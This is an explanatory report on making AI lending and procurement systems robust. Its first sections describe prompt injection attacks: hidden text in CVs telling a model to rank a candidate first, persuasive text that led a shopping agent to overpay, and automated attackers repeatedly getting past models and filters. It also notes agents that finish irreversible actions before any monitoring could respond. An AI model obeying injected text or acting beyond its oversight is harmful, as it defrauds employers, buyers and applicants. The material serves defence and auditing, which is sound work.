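A job applicant with five years of experience may write "ten years" on their CV. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not correct the resulting ranking, because it only stops the model from treating data as instructions. The lender needs to check the claim with a former employer, much as it checks stated debts against a credit register.

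Real applicants who hide text in their CVs seem to prefer adding qualifications and keywords to giving the model instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ for text that software can extract but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. They flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. They call all of these prompt injection, but in more than 90% of them the hidden text contained only skills, experience or job-related keywords. Only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400 of those searched, contained instructions to the model.

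Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, presumably to fool keyword searches. In the dataset that goes back that far, the share of flagged CVs rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues call their total a lower bound, which is debatable because their manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was false. They found no hidden text in 100 unflagged CVs, but that sample is too small to rule out hidden text in up to 3% of unflagged CVs.

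### What one sentence can do to a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, and added one sentence to one CV that either praised the candidate or told the model to rate them above everyone else. They shuffled the order of the CVs and repeated each test 100 times. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, and in the other, five had ten years. The table shows the average number of places the altered CV gained.

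| Model and candidate | Praise | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, equal candidates | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidate | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced candidate | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates start at an average rank of 5.5, so the average gain can't exceed 4.5 places, and with DeepSeek it came close to that. If the five less experienced candidates start in the bottom five places, their average rank is eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places takes a candidate from there to first or second. With DeepSeek and the instruction, less experienced candidates seem to have routinely overtaken better ones, though Baxi and colleagues describe this as happening "occasionally".

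The advantage shrank as more candidates hid text in their CVs, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished once about 80% did. That doesn't help employers much at present, because if 1% of applicants hide text, one who does so in a pool of ten has a 91% chance of being the only one. The experiment covered one job and two models that are now dated, so the size of the gains won't carry over to newer models. Praise and instructions need separate tests, since the praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini but the model often followed the instruction.

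### Purchasing agents and recommendations

Sellers, like job applicants, have a motive to manipulate a model that reads what they write. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes a shopping agent that bought at close to the lowest price until the testers planted persuasive text in search results and on product pages. The agent then chose options two to three times as expensive, although its task had not changed. In one run, the lowest price it saw was $13.71, but it paid $49.99 after reading that premium products last three times as long and that athletes choose them. Such claims look like ordinary advertising, so a filter that searches for commands would probably miss them.

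Such a filter would have even less to detect in the test from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026). The test offers an agent three pack sizes of the same soft drink and adds false bestseller badges to the picture of the agent's least preferred size, without changing any text or ratings.

A competitor can also use a review to keep an agent from buying a product. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) simulates this by adding an instruction to a randomly chosen review in a shop with about 1.2 million products. The test uses only products that the agent picks in at least three of five trials without an attack, so that ordinary variation in the agent's choices isn't mistaken for a successful attack.

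The lender might ask an assistant to recommend a supplier of credit data based on the suppliers' brochures. The lender could test the assistant by adapting the method of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which changes one feature of a product listing at a time in a mock shop. It could add a sentence of praise to one brochure, then a false customer rating, then an instruction to the assistant, and count how often each changes the recommendation. If praise alone changes it, the lender should have the assistant extract prices and contract terms, and compare the offers by criteria set in advance.

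### One attempt and many

The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people attack AI agents, and it uses the best attacks to test other models. The version of this test in Anthropic's system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
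| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

An attacker's success rate for one attempt matters most when the attacker sends the same document to many businesses. If the attacker keeps trying one lender, that lender needs the success rate over repeated attempts, which it can't always calculate from the single-attempt rate. The earlier calculation for 300 variants of a loan application works only if the attempts are independent.

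For Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 attack runs succeeded, or 0.07%. The same calculation, which assumes that attempts are independent, then gives 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, matching the measured rates. But it fails for an older model on an earlier benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts worked 63% of the time. The calculation would have given 99%. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on them achieved little.

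The choice of attacks also affects the results. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, though some test settings had also changed.

All these attacks came from a fixed list, but a determined attacker adapts. Gray Swan therefore trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of its attempts succeeded, and it got through at least once on 38 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practised on the same tasks used in the test. A business can still expect a similar attacker if its invoice-reading product is one that attackers can buy and practise on themselves.

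Every successful attack in that test was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests because a safety filter for hacking-related content diverted them to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A lender that switches to a backup model when the main one is unavailable therefore has to test the backup as well.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over single attempts, compared with 96.23% for the previous model. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and in its tests, so a different kind of attacker might do better. But GPT-Red is more thorough than most people. In an earlier comparison against GPT-5.1, OpenAI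 found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages aren't the probability of a real breach. Buyers can't always use them to compare products either. In a comparison of developers' documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The lender should ask its supplier for results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or run the tests itself.

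### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on successful attacks until it ignores them, but more examples don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers collected attacks with two automated tools and retrained the same small model on each collection. New attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, compared with at most 11 against the version trained on 4,282. The tests were small, but three of the four set-ups showed this pattern. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words.

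The researchers then built a system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The trained agent completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training.

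An input filter examines each document before the model acts on it. In one test from the same study, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But it discarded every suspicious document along with the data the agent needed, so the agent completed only 16% of its real tasks.

General filters also do badly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100, PromptArmor found seven, and DataSentinel found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 CVs. Filters that look for commands will miss hidden lists of skills. The researchers' own two detectors compare what a person can see with what software extracts, and between 86% and 93% of their flags were correct. The cheaper one costs about $0.0001 per CV. The 100 test cases were ones that both new detectors had found, so the comparison doesn't measure how many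 cases those detectors miss.

Some false alarms came from watermarks and decorative text, so the lender should remove hidden text and assess what is left rather than reject the applicant. This removes hidden false claims as well as hidden commands, but it doesn't address any that are visible.

Filters are better at slowing down a persistent attacker than at stopping one. When Anthropic added its own filter to the test with the strong automated attacker, the share of successful attempts fell from 57% to 13%, but the attacker got through at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks.

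### Limiting what the model can do

The lender can also design the system so that a successful injection can do little harm. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* proposes that one component read the document and another act, with only values of a fixed type passing between them. For each CV, the reading component could return a whole number of years from 0 to 50 and a yes or no for each required qualification. Ordinary code would then rank the candidates. As with the fixed list of transaction categories for a downloaded model, an injected sentence could only falsify a value, for instance by turning five years into fifteen. The component that sends emails never receives the sentence. If the system reads each CV in a separate run, one applicant's text can't affect another's result.

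A fixed format is less flexible. It has no room for an unusual career that a good recruiter would notice, and adding a free-text field would let instructions through again. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends accepting such restrictions. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

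Few commercial products follow this principle. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 98 of the 100 agents assessed could read private data, take in untrusted content and act on the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft of private data in Anthropic's email example. In 38% of the agents, irreversible actions finished before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Independent verification supported only 17% of the credits the assessors gave for defences, so a buyer can't rely on the vendor's description.

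Human approval can stop an action before it happens, but only if the approver sees the original document. A manager who reads only the model's summary will approve whatever the injection made the model write. People also stop paying attention if they have to approve hundreds of routine items a day, so the lender should reserve approval for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Will better models solve the problem?

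In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser tests, which led The Decoder to write that prompt injection might be solved. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is real progress, but the result also depended on two layers of software around the model, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of the attacks succeeded.

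Others expect some attacks to keep succeeding. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting to them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they use the current class of language models. Willison describes a test in which 6,000 attempts against an email assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 failed. He agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

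The statistics support his caution. If the 6,000 attempts were a random sample of future ones, we could be 95% confident that at most 0.05% of future attempts would succeed. But attackers don't choose at random, so the real rate could be higher. A low failure rate may well be enough for a model that drafts replies for an employee to check. If the model moves money, the lender should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the loss from each.

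### Paying an invoice

Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read its suppliers' invoices. The model has no access to email or payments. It can only fill in six fields: supplier number, invoice number, date, order number, amount and cost category. Ordinary code then takes the bank account from the lender's verified supplier record and ignores any account number on the invoice. The code also compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and sends every payment above €5,000 to an employee, who sees the original invoice.

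Injected text therefore can't redirect a payment to a new account, but it can still put false values in the six fields.

| What the injection changes | Possible result | What catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The amount, from €1,200 to €4,900 | The supplier gets €3,700 too much | Comparison with the order and delivery record |
| The supplier number | Another approved supplier gets the money | The order belongs to a different supplier |
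| The invoice number | The lender pays the same bill twice | A running total of payments for each order |
| The date | The lender pays too early | Payment terms in the supplier record |
| The cost category | The accounts are wrong, but no money is lost | An accountant's monthly sample |
| A required field, left blank | A genuine bill goes unpaid | An employee reads every incomplete result |

A dishonest supplier can achieve the first of these without an injection by printing €4,900 on the invoice. The comparison with the order catches that too, along with accidental misreadings by the model.

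Bills without a purchase order, such as those for electricity or legal advice, are harder to check. A supplier could send many of them, each just under €5,000, so the lender also needs a monthly limit for each supplier. If 2,000 such bills arrive in a year, having an employee read them all at €6 each would cost €12,000.

To estimate the effect of these limits, suppose a supplier sends 200 malicious bills without an order in one month, and each has a 0.2% chance of fooling the model. The chance that at least one works is 33%. If the model could pay any amount to any account and the lender had €400,000 in the bank, the expected loss could reach about €132,000. With a monthly limit of €5,000 for each supplier, it is at most €1,650. If the model were ten times as resistant but had no limit, the expected loss could still reach about €16,000.

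The fraudster's best remaining option is to get the supplier record changed. If the lender let the same model update its records, a convincing email about a new bank account would be enough. Instead, an employee should phone the supplier on the number already on file, and a second employee should approve the change.

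## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

Before any of the lender's systems goes live, somebody has to decide whether the test results justify using it. A system can pass every test its developers ran and still be unfit for release, for instance because nobody tested it on the applicants it will mostly serve. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a test, which shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, from an audit, which assesses whether the evidence supports a stated claim.

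### The lender's evidence table

Suppose the invented lender wants to release version 12 of its system for loans of up to €15,000, and its sales team wants to use it for larger loans too. The system now gets data on debts from a credit register and on income from bank records, but the link to the banks sometimes fails, leaving the income blank. The reviewer sets out the evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Test | Result | Not covered | Decision |
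| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing income changes at most 2% of decisions for applicants who aren't self-employed | Income deleted from 2,000 recent applications | 20 changes, so at most 1.45% with 95% confidence | Income and employment history missing together | Release |
| The same for self-employed applicants | The same, with 2,000 self-employed applicants | 220 changes, or 11% | The same | Restrict |
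| False answers in unverified fields could get at most 1% of refused applicants approved | Every possible answer tried on 299 refused applications | No approvals | Forged employer letters, debts to relatives | Release |
| Predicted and actual default rates differ by less than one percentage point | 10,000 loans from the year after the training data | 5.1% predicted, 5.6% actual | A recession, refused applicants | Release |
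| The model also works for loans above €15,000 | 60 past loans | Five defaults | Almost everything | Refuse |

For the first claim, the reviewer checks that the team set the limit and the sample size before the test and drew cases from every website. The reviewer also reruns a few dozen cases on the exact version that will go live. The reviewer then turns to the fourth column. If the lender's logs show that income and employment history are often missing together, the team has to test that combination before release. If it has happened twice in three years, the reviewer can accept the gap and record it.

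The three claims that hold don't make up for the two that fail. Each release decision covers one use, so the lender can release the system for small loans but not for large ones. If the third claim had failed, the reviewer would have had to hold back all automatic approvals, because any applicant could exploit the weakness.

Five defaults in 60 large loans are consistent with a true default rate of about 3% to 18%, so the lender can't tell whether these loans are worth making. Measuring a default rate near 8% to within two percentage points would take about 700 completed loans. Meanwhile, the lender could let employees decide on large loans while the model calculates each loan's risk without affecting the decision.

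### Narrowing the permitted use

The lender could repair the code that fills in missing incomes for self-employed people, but that takes time, and the team would have to test the repaired version on new cases. Until then, whenever a self-employed applicant's income is blank, the system can send the application to an employee instead of deciding it. The employee asks for the income and a document to prove it. If no document were required, an applicant could block the link to their bank on purpose and give a false income by phone.

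If 7,500 of the lender's 50,000 applicants a year are self-employed, and the income is missing for 4% of them, employees have to handle 300 applications. At €6 each, this costs €1,800. Letting the system decide instead would change about 33 decisions. At €400 per changed decision, including the harm to applicants, this would cost about €13,000.

The failed claim about self-employed applicants no longer matters, but the lender now depends on the software sending all these applications to an employee. The team can test this by deleting the income from 299 self-employed applications and checking where each one goes. It should also delete the employment status from some of them, because the software could treat an application with neither entry as an ordinary one. The safest rule is therefore to treat an unknown status as self-employed.

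Narrowing the system's scope works only if the system can identify the excluded cases before it decides. It can identify people who are self-employed, but not the 11% whose decisions would change, because that would require the missing income.

### Independent validation in US banks

The most developed account of independent review comes from banking. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't apply to the European lender in this example, which can still use the same method.

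Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, is whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. A reviewer reading the lender's tree would question a branch that treats very large debts as safe, and could then discover the unrecorded guarantors. For models too complex to read, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models.

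The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened later, as in the fourth row of the lender's table. This takes at least a year for a model that predicts default within 12 months, so before release the lender has to rely on past loans. The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

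All of this depends on "effective challenge", the regulators' term for critical analysis by objective experts. The experts need enough knowledge to find mistakes, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them corrected. A junior analyst who reports to the head of model development may understand the tree perfectly but lacks the independence and standing. A separate validation department isn't necessary, since the regulators consider the rigour of the review more important than how the organisation is structured.

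The amount of work should match what is at stake. The regulators judge how material a model is by combining its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the business relies on its output. A bank may only need to list and monitor an immaterial model. A model that decides all of a lender's consumer loans would need a full review.

Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but SR 26-2 allows for exceptions, such as an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. Using a model this way is riskier than the restriction in the lender's table, because a bank that hasn't finished validation may not know what to restrict, while the lender already knows which applications its system handles badly.

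The definition of a model also leaves a gap, because it covers complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory but not simple arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules. The lender's tree fits the definition because an algorithm derived it statistically from past loans. The code that converts yearly incomes to monthly ones probably doesn't fit, but a mistake there could cause thousands of wrong decisions, so a reviewer should examine both.

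### Is voluntary guidance enough?

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls.

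In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds. They don't appear to have done so by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems, but that is a separate request.

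The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that on 4 November the agency gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative and agentic AI. The framework covers permissions, human approval, records of what a system did and ways to shut it down. It creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

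The case for this flexible approach is that no single procedure suits every bank. A small bank with one simple scoring formula, for example, would gain little from a global bank's validation programme. Detailed testing rules could also become outdated as quickly as the technology does. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the largest risks.

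An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many questions about AI themselves, especially about agents. Voluntary guidance also puts reviewers in a weaker position than a binding rule would when a sales director wants to launch next week, because they can only recommend good practice. Effective challenge requires a reviewer with standing, but the bank decides whether to give anyone that standing.

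Bank examiners are asking about AI even though the guidance is voluntary. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks to map how they use AI in lending and how they oversee vendors. By October, examiners were also asking what limits banks place on AI agents and how they would shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). But these conversations are private, so a bank can't learn from them what evidence satisfied an examiner at another bank.

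Flexibility makes sense for tests and limits, which have to differ between a fraud filter and a mortgage model, but there is less reason for it in the basic procedure. A rule that every bank must write down its claims about an important model, and have them reviewed by someone who can block the release, would cost fairly little and probably not become outdated.

### What a robustness audit should cover

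Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues published a much more detailed list in October 2026. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and added a 44th after two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover outside suppliers. The table shows the requirements that would help the lender's reviewer most.

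| Requirement | Agreed | What it would mean for the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document evidence, limits and unresolved problems | 87% | The fourth column of the table goes to whoever signs the release |
| Check failures across the whole system | 84% | Trace a wrong refusal through the form, the import code, the tree and the employee |
| Reassess after significant changes | 84% | Retraining the tree reopens the decision |
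| Define the claim, its conditions and its exclusions | 81% | The claim on default rates excludes a recession |
| Involve experts early | 81% | A debt collector explains when call counts enter the database |
| Specify what the reviewer may inspect | 80% | The reviewer gets code and logs as well as the test report |
| State intended and unsuitable uses | 77% | Loans of up to €15,000 only |
| Include an independent review | 76% | The reviewer didn't build the model, and the report discloses who pays them |
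| Assess outside components | Not rated | The lender finds out what happens if the credit register changes its format |

Overall, 81% of the ratings were favourable. But the study measured whether people considered the requirements relevant, not whether audits that follow them find more faults. Few people would disagree, for example, that an audit should check data quality. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. About 57% were under 25, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Only 42 of the 128 had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. The accounting firm Deloitte, which sells audits, paid for part of the research but had no role in designing it or interpreting the results.

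The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several respondents wanted the depth of an audit to depend on the risk, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems. Others pointed out that using a protective technique doesn't prove that it works. For example, a lender that has trained its model on altered applications still has to show that the new model resists them. The researchers plan to turn the list of requirements into a tool for choosing tests. Until someone tries the requirements in real audits, the list is best used as a reminder of what to ask.

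### Choosing the test after seeing the result

A team can undermine a sound test by deciding afterwards what counts as a pass. Suppose 31 of 2,000 decisions change when income is missing, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%. That is acceptable under the lender's earlier break-even rate of 2.25%, which counts only its own costs, but not under the 1.5% rate, which also counts harm to applicants. Both rates are easy to defend, so a team that waits for the result can choose the one that lets it launch.

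The team can also give a false impression by choosing which tests to report. If it tries 20 kinds of damaged data and reports only the 16 that the system handled well, every figure in the report is correct but the overall picture is false. The reviewer should ask for the dated test plan and the log of every run, and compare both with the report. Unplanned tests are still useful for finding faults, but if one suggests a new claim, the team has to confirm it on new cases.

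### Relying on evidence from an older version

When the lender adds the rule for self-employed applicants, version 12 becomes version 13. The team can rerun its automatic tests overnight, so it has little reason to carry over the old results. Collecting new outcomes would take a year, but the earlier comparison with actual defaults still holds if both versions calculate exactly the same risk for the same 10,000 past loans. Retraining the tree invalidates that comparison, even if nothing else changes.

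In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people with experience of systems that use machine learning. Nineteen named keeping track of model versions among their main difficulties, and 14 said they lacked adequate documentation of how a model was trained and on what data. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and ran the survey to evaluate safeguards they had designed, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are elsewhere.

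Testing tools can also be out of date. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only five had changes to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Another 22 had none, and the owner of the remaining tool had closed it to further changes. The inactive tools included CleverHans, which more than 6,400 GitHub users had starred, so popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still maintained.

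An inactive tool may still work, but it may lack recent attacks or run incorrectly with newer software. The researchers recommend recording the exact version of the tool, its settings and the software it ran on. The lender's reviewer could also try the tool on an old model with a known weakness. If the tool misses that weakness, a clean result on the new model means little. Most of the 28 tools focus on evasion, and only five target traditional machine-learning models, so the lender may do better with its own exhaustive check of the tree.

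### Testing the model instead of the system

Suppose the developers test the tree by itself. Their script replaces each missing income with the typical income of past applicants, and only 1% of decisions change. But in the live system, the import code records a blank income as zero, so the tree places these applicants in its lowest income group and refuses them all. If the lender normally approves 60% of applicants, a missing income changes 60% of decisions. The developers' 1% figure is correct for the tree alone, but applicants' outcomes depend on the whole system.

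The reviewer can prevent this by submitting test applications through the real form and following them to the final letter. These tests have to include the employees because, for example, if nobody answers the phone, an employee might enter a guess so that the application can proceed.

Finding such faults before release is important because they are easy to miss afterwards. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 of the 30 respondents named silent failure, in which a model gives wrong results without warning, as a main problem in live systems, while only nine named attacks. When asked how they discover that a model isn't working properly, 19 mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. User feedback is a poor way for a lender to detect wrongful refusals, since the people refused usually have no way of knowing that the decision was wrong.

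### Buying a model that nobody may inspect

A vendor may refuse to reveal its code, training data or methods. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still validate the product, either itself or through an outside party, and understand its design and the data behind it. The Federal Reserve and the other two regulators accept that banks often get less information about a vendor's model than about their own, but they apply the same principles to both.

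If the lender buys a risk score, it can ask the vendor to score 10,000 of the lender's past loans, then compare the scores with the outcomes. To rule out leakage, the lender has to require that each score use only information the vendor had on the day of the application, and find out whether the vendor trained the model on those loans.

The lender can also delete or alter entries and see how the score changes. These tests may be enough to support an average-case claim but rarely a worst-case one, because the lender can't see where the model's cut-offs are. The lender also can't rule out a hidden trigger.

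An independent expert could inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the lender. If the vendor refuses that too, the reviewer can restrict the score to uses where a mistake does limited damage, such as choosing which applications an employee reads first. The vendor could also replace the model after the reviewer approves it, so the contract should require the vendor to announce every new version in advance and keep the old one available until the lender has repeated its tests.

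## Monitoring the system and falling back when it fails

Websites, borrowers and the economy keep changing after the lender releases its system, so the lender has to notice when its test results no longer hold. It also needs a fallback, a procedure that takes over when the model is unavailable, its prediction is uncertain, or an application falls outside the conditions the lender tested.

### What to watch and how soon it shows

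| What the lender watches | When a problem shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Within minutes or hours | Incomes from one website arrive blank |
| Mix of applicants and predicted risks | Within days or weeks | More applicants have large debts |
| First payments | After one or two months | More borrowers than usual miss them |
| Defaults | After 12 months | Mortgage holders default more often than the tree predicted |

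Broken inputs are the easiest to catch. If income is normally missing for 4% of applicants, the chance of five blanks in a row is about one in 10 million, so the lender can raise an alarm after the fifth.

Wrong predictions take much longer to show. Until the outcomes are known, banks check whether their customers still resemble those in the training data, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). In supply-chain forecasting, *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that statistical tests on the data detected changes in six days, while a method based on forecast errors took 12 days but raised fewer false alarms. A lender would have to wait a year to measure the equivalent errors.

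Missed first payments help to fill the gap. If the lender makes 2,500 loans a month and 1% of borrowers usually miss the first payment, it expects about 25 missed first payments, give or take ten. A month with 45 is a clear warning. The lender gets no such signal about applicants the system rejects, except for those it approves anyway by lottery.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure of drift, meaning change over time, in credit scoring. To calculate it, the lender divides applicants into bands, for example by predicted risk, and compares each band's earlier share p with its current share q:

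PSI = sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Suppose the share of applicants in the low-risk band has fallen from 50% to 40%, the middle band has stayed at 30%, and the high-risk band has risen from 20% to 30%.

| Band | Before | Now | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

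The index is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, and a value above 0.25 requires action. The lender would therefore do nothing, although its riskiest band has grown by half. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) builds on Yurdakul's later work to replace the fixed limits with a test that accounts for sample size. With n earlier cases and m current ones, the lender multiplies the index by nm/(n + m). If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With three bands, the result would then exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time.

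The lender gets 50,000 applications a year, or about 137 a day. If it compares one day's applications with 40,000 earlier ones, an index of 0.063 gives a test result of 8.6. Chance alone would produce a value this high about 1.4% of the time, so the lender could detect the shift within a day. In a hypothetical example from Ba, the share of a bank chatbot's messages about balances rises from 25% to 33%. The index is only 0.036, but with 5,000 messages in each period, the test result is about 90, well above the limit of 9.5.

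With enough data, though, even trivial changes pass this test. If the shares moved only to 49%, 30% and 21%, the index would be 0.0007, yet a full year of applications would give a test result of about 15. The test can rule out chance as the cause, but the lender still has to work out how many decisions or defaults the change affects.

### False alarms

With small samples, the customary limits produce the opposite problem, false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data in which nothing changed. With ten bands, an alarm limit of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the stability index gave a false alarm on all 30 days. It gave 29 false alarms at 100 cases a day, an average of 1.6 at 200, and almost none above 250.

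Chance explains much of this. With ten bands and a large reference sample, random variation alone gives an average index of about nine divided by the number of new cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases. Chance doesn't fully explain the 29 alarms at 100 cases, where a single field should exceed 0.2 only about 2% of the time. Nearly empty bands may have contributed, because a few cases more or less can greatly change the logarithms calculated for them.

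The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. It also detected a large shift in age on up to 90% of days. Singh concludes that a stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The claim about false alarms is doubtful for this experiment, because the detailed tables show the same number of them with and without the stricter limit.

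If the lender tests 20 independent fields every day at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm a day, and employees will soon ignore the alarms. Testing each field at the 0.25% level cuts this to about one false alarm every 20 days, but small changes then take longer to detect. Weekly tests would reduce alarms further and suit slow changes, as long as the checks for broken inputs run continuously.

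### Why changed inputs don't always mean worse predictions

On real loan records, *CredWise* (2026) found that the stability index for borrowers' revolving credit use, measured against a 2007–2016 baseline, rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The 2018 value is well into the customary "action" range, but the paper notes that drift alone doesn't establish that a model has got worse.

The strongest evidence comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested drift detectors on two pre-trained tabular models and 14 datasets. On one set of income data, the models' accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm practically every time. On credit-card defaults, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which the researchers class as benign, and nine of the 15 nearly always raised an alarm. A lender might well care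 about a 2.8-point drop, so the income result is clearer evidence of false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector that briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying correct on known ones. If the model is easy to retrain this way, the new cases probably differ from the old. The better of the detector's two versions caught at least 99% of harmful shifts on six of seven datasets, but gave false alarms almost every time on two of the seven datasets with benign shifts. The researchers chose a setting for each dataset using examples of the shift, which a lender wouldn't have in advance. They also exclude label shift, concept shift and engineering errors, which are among a lender's main worries.

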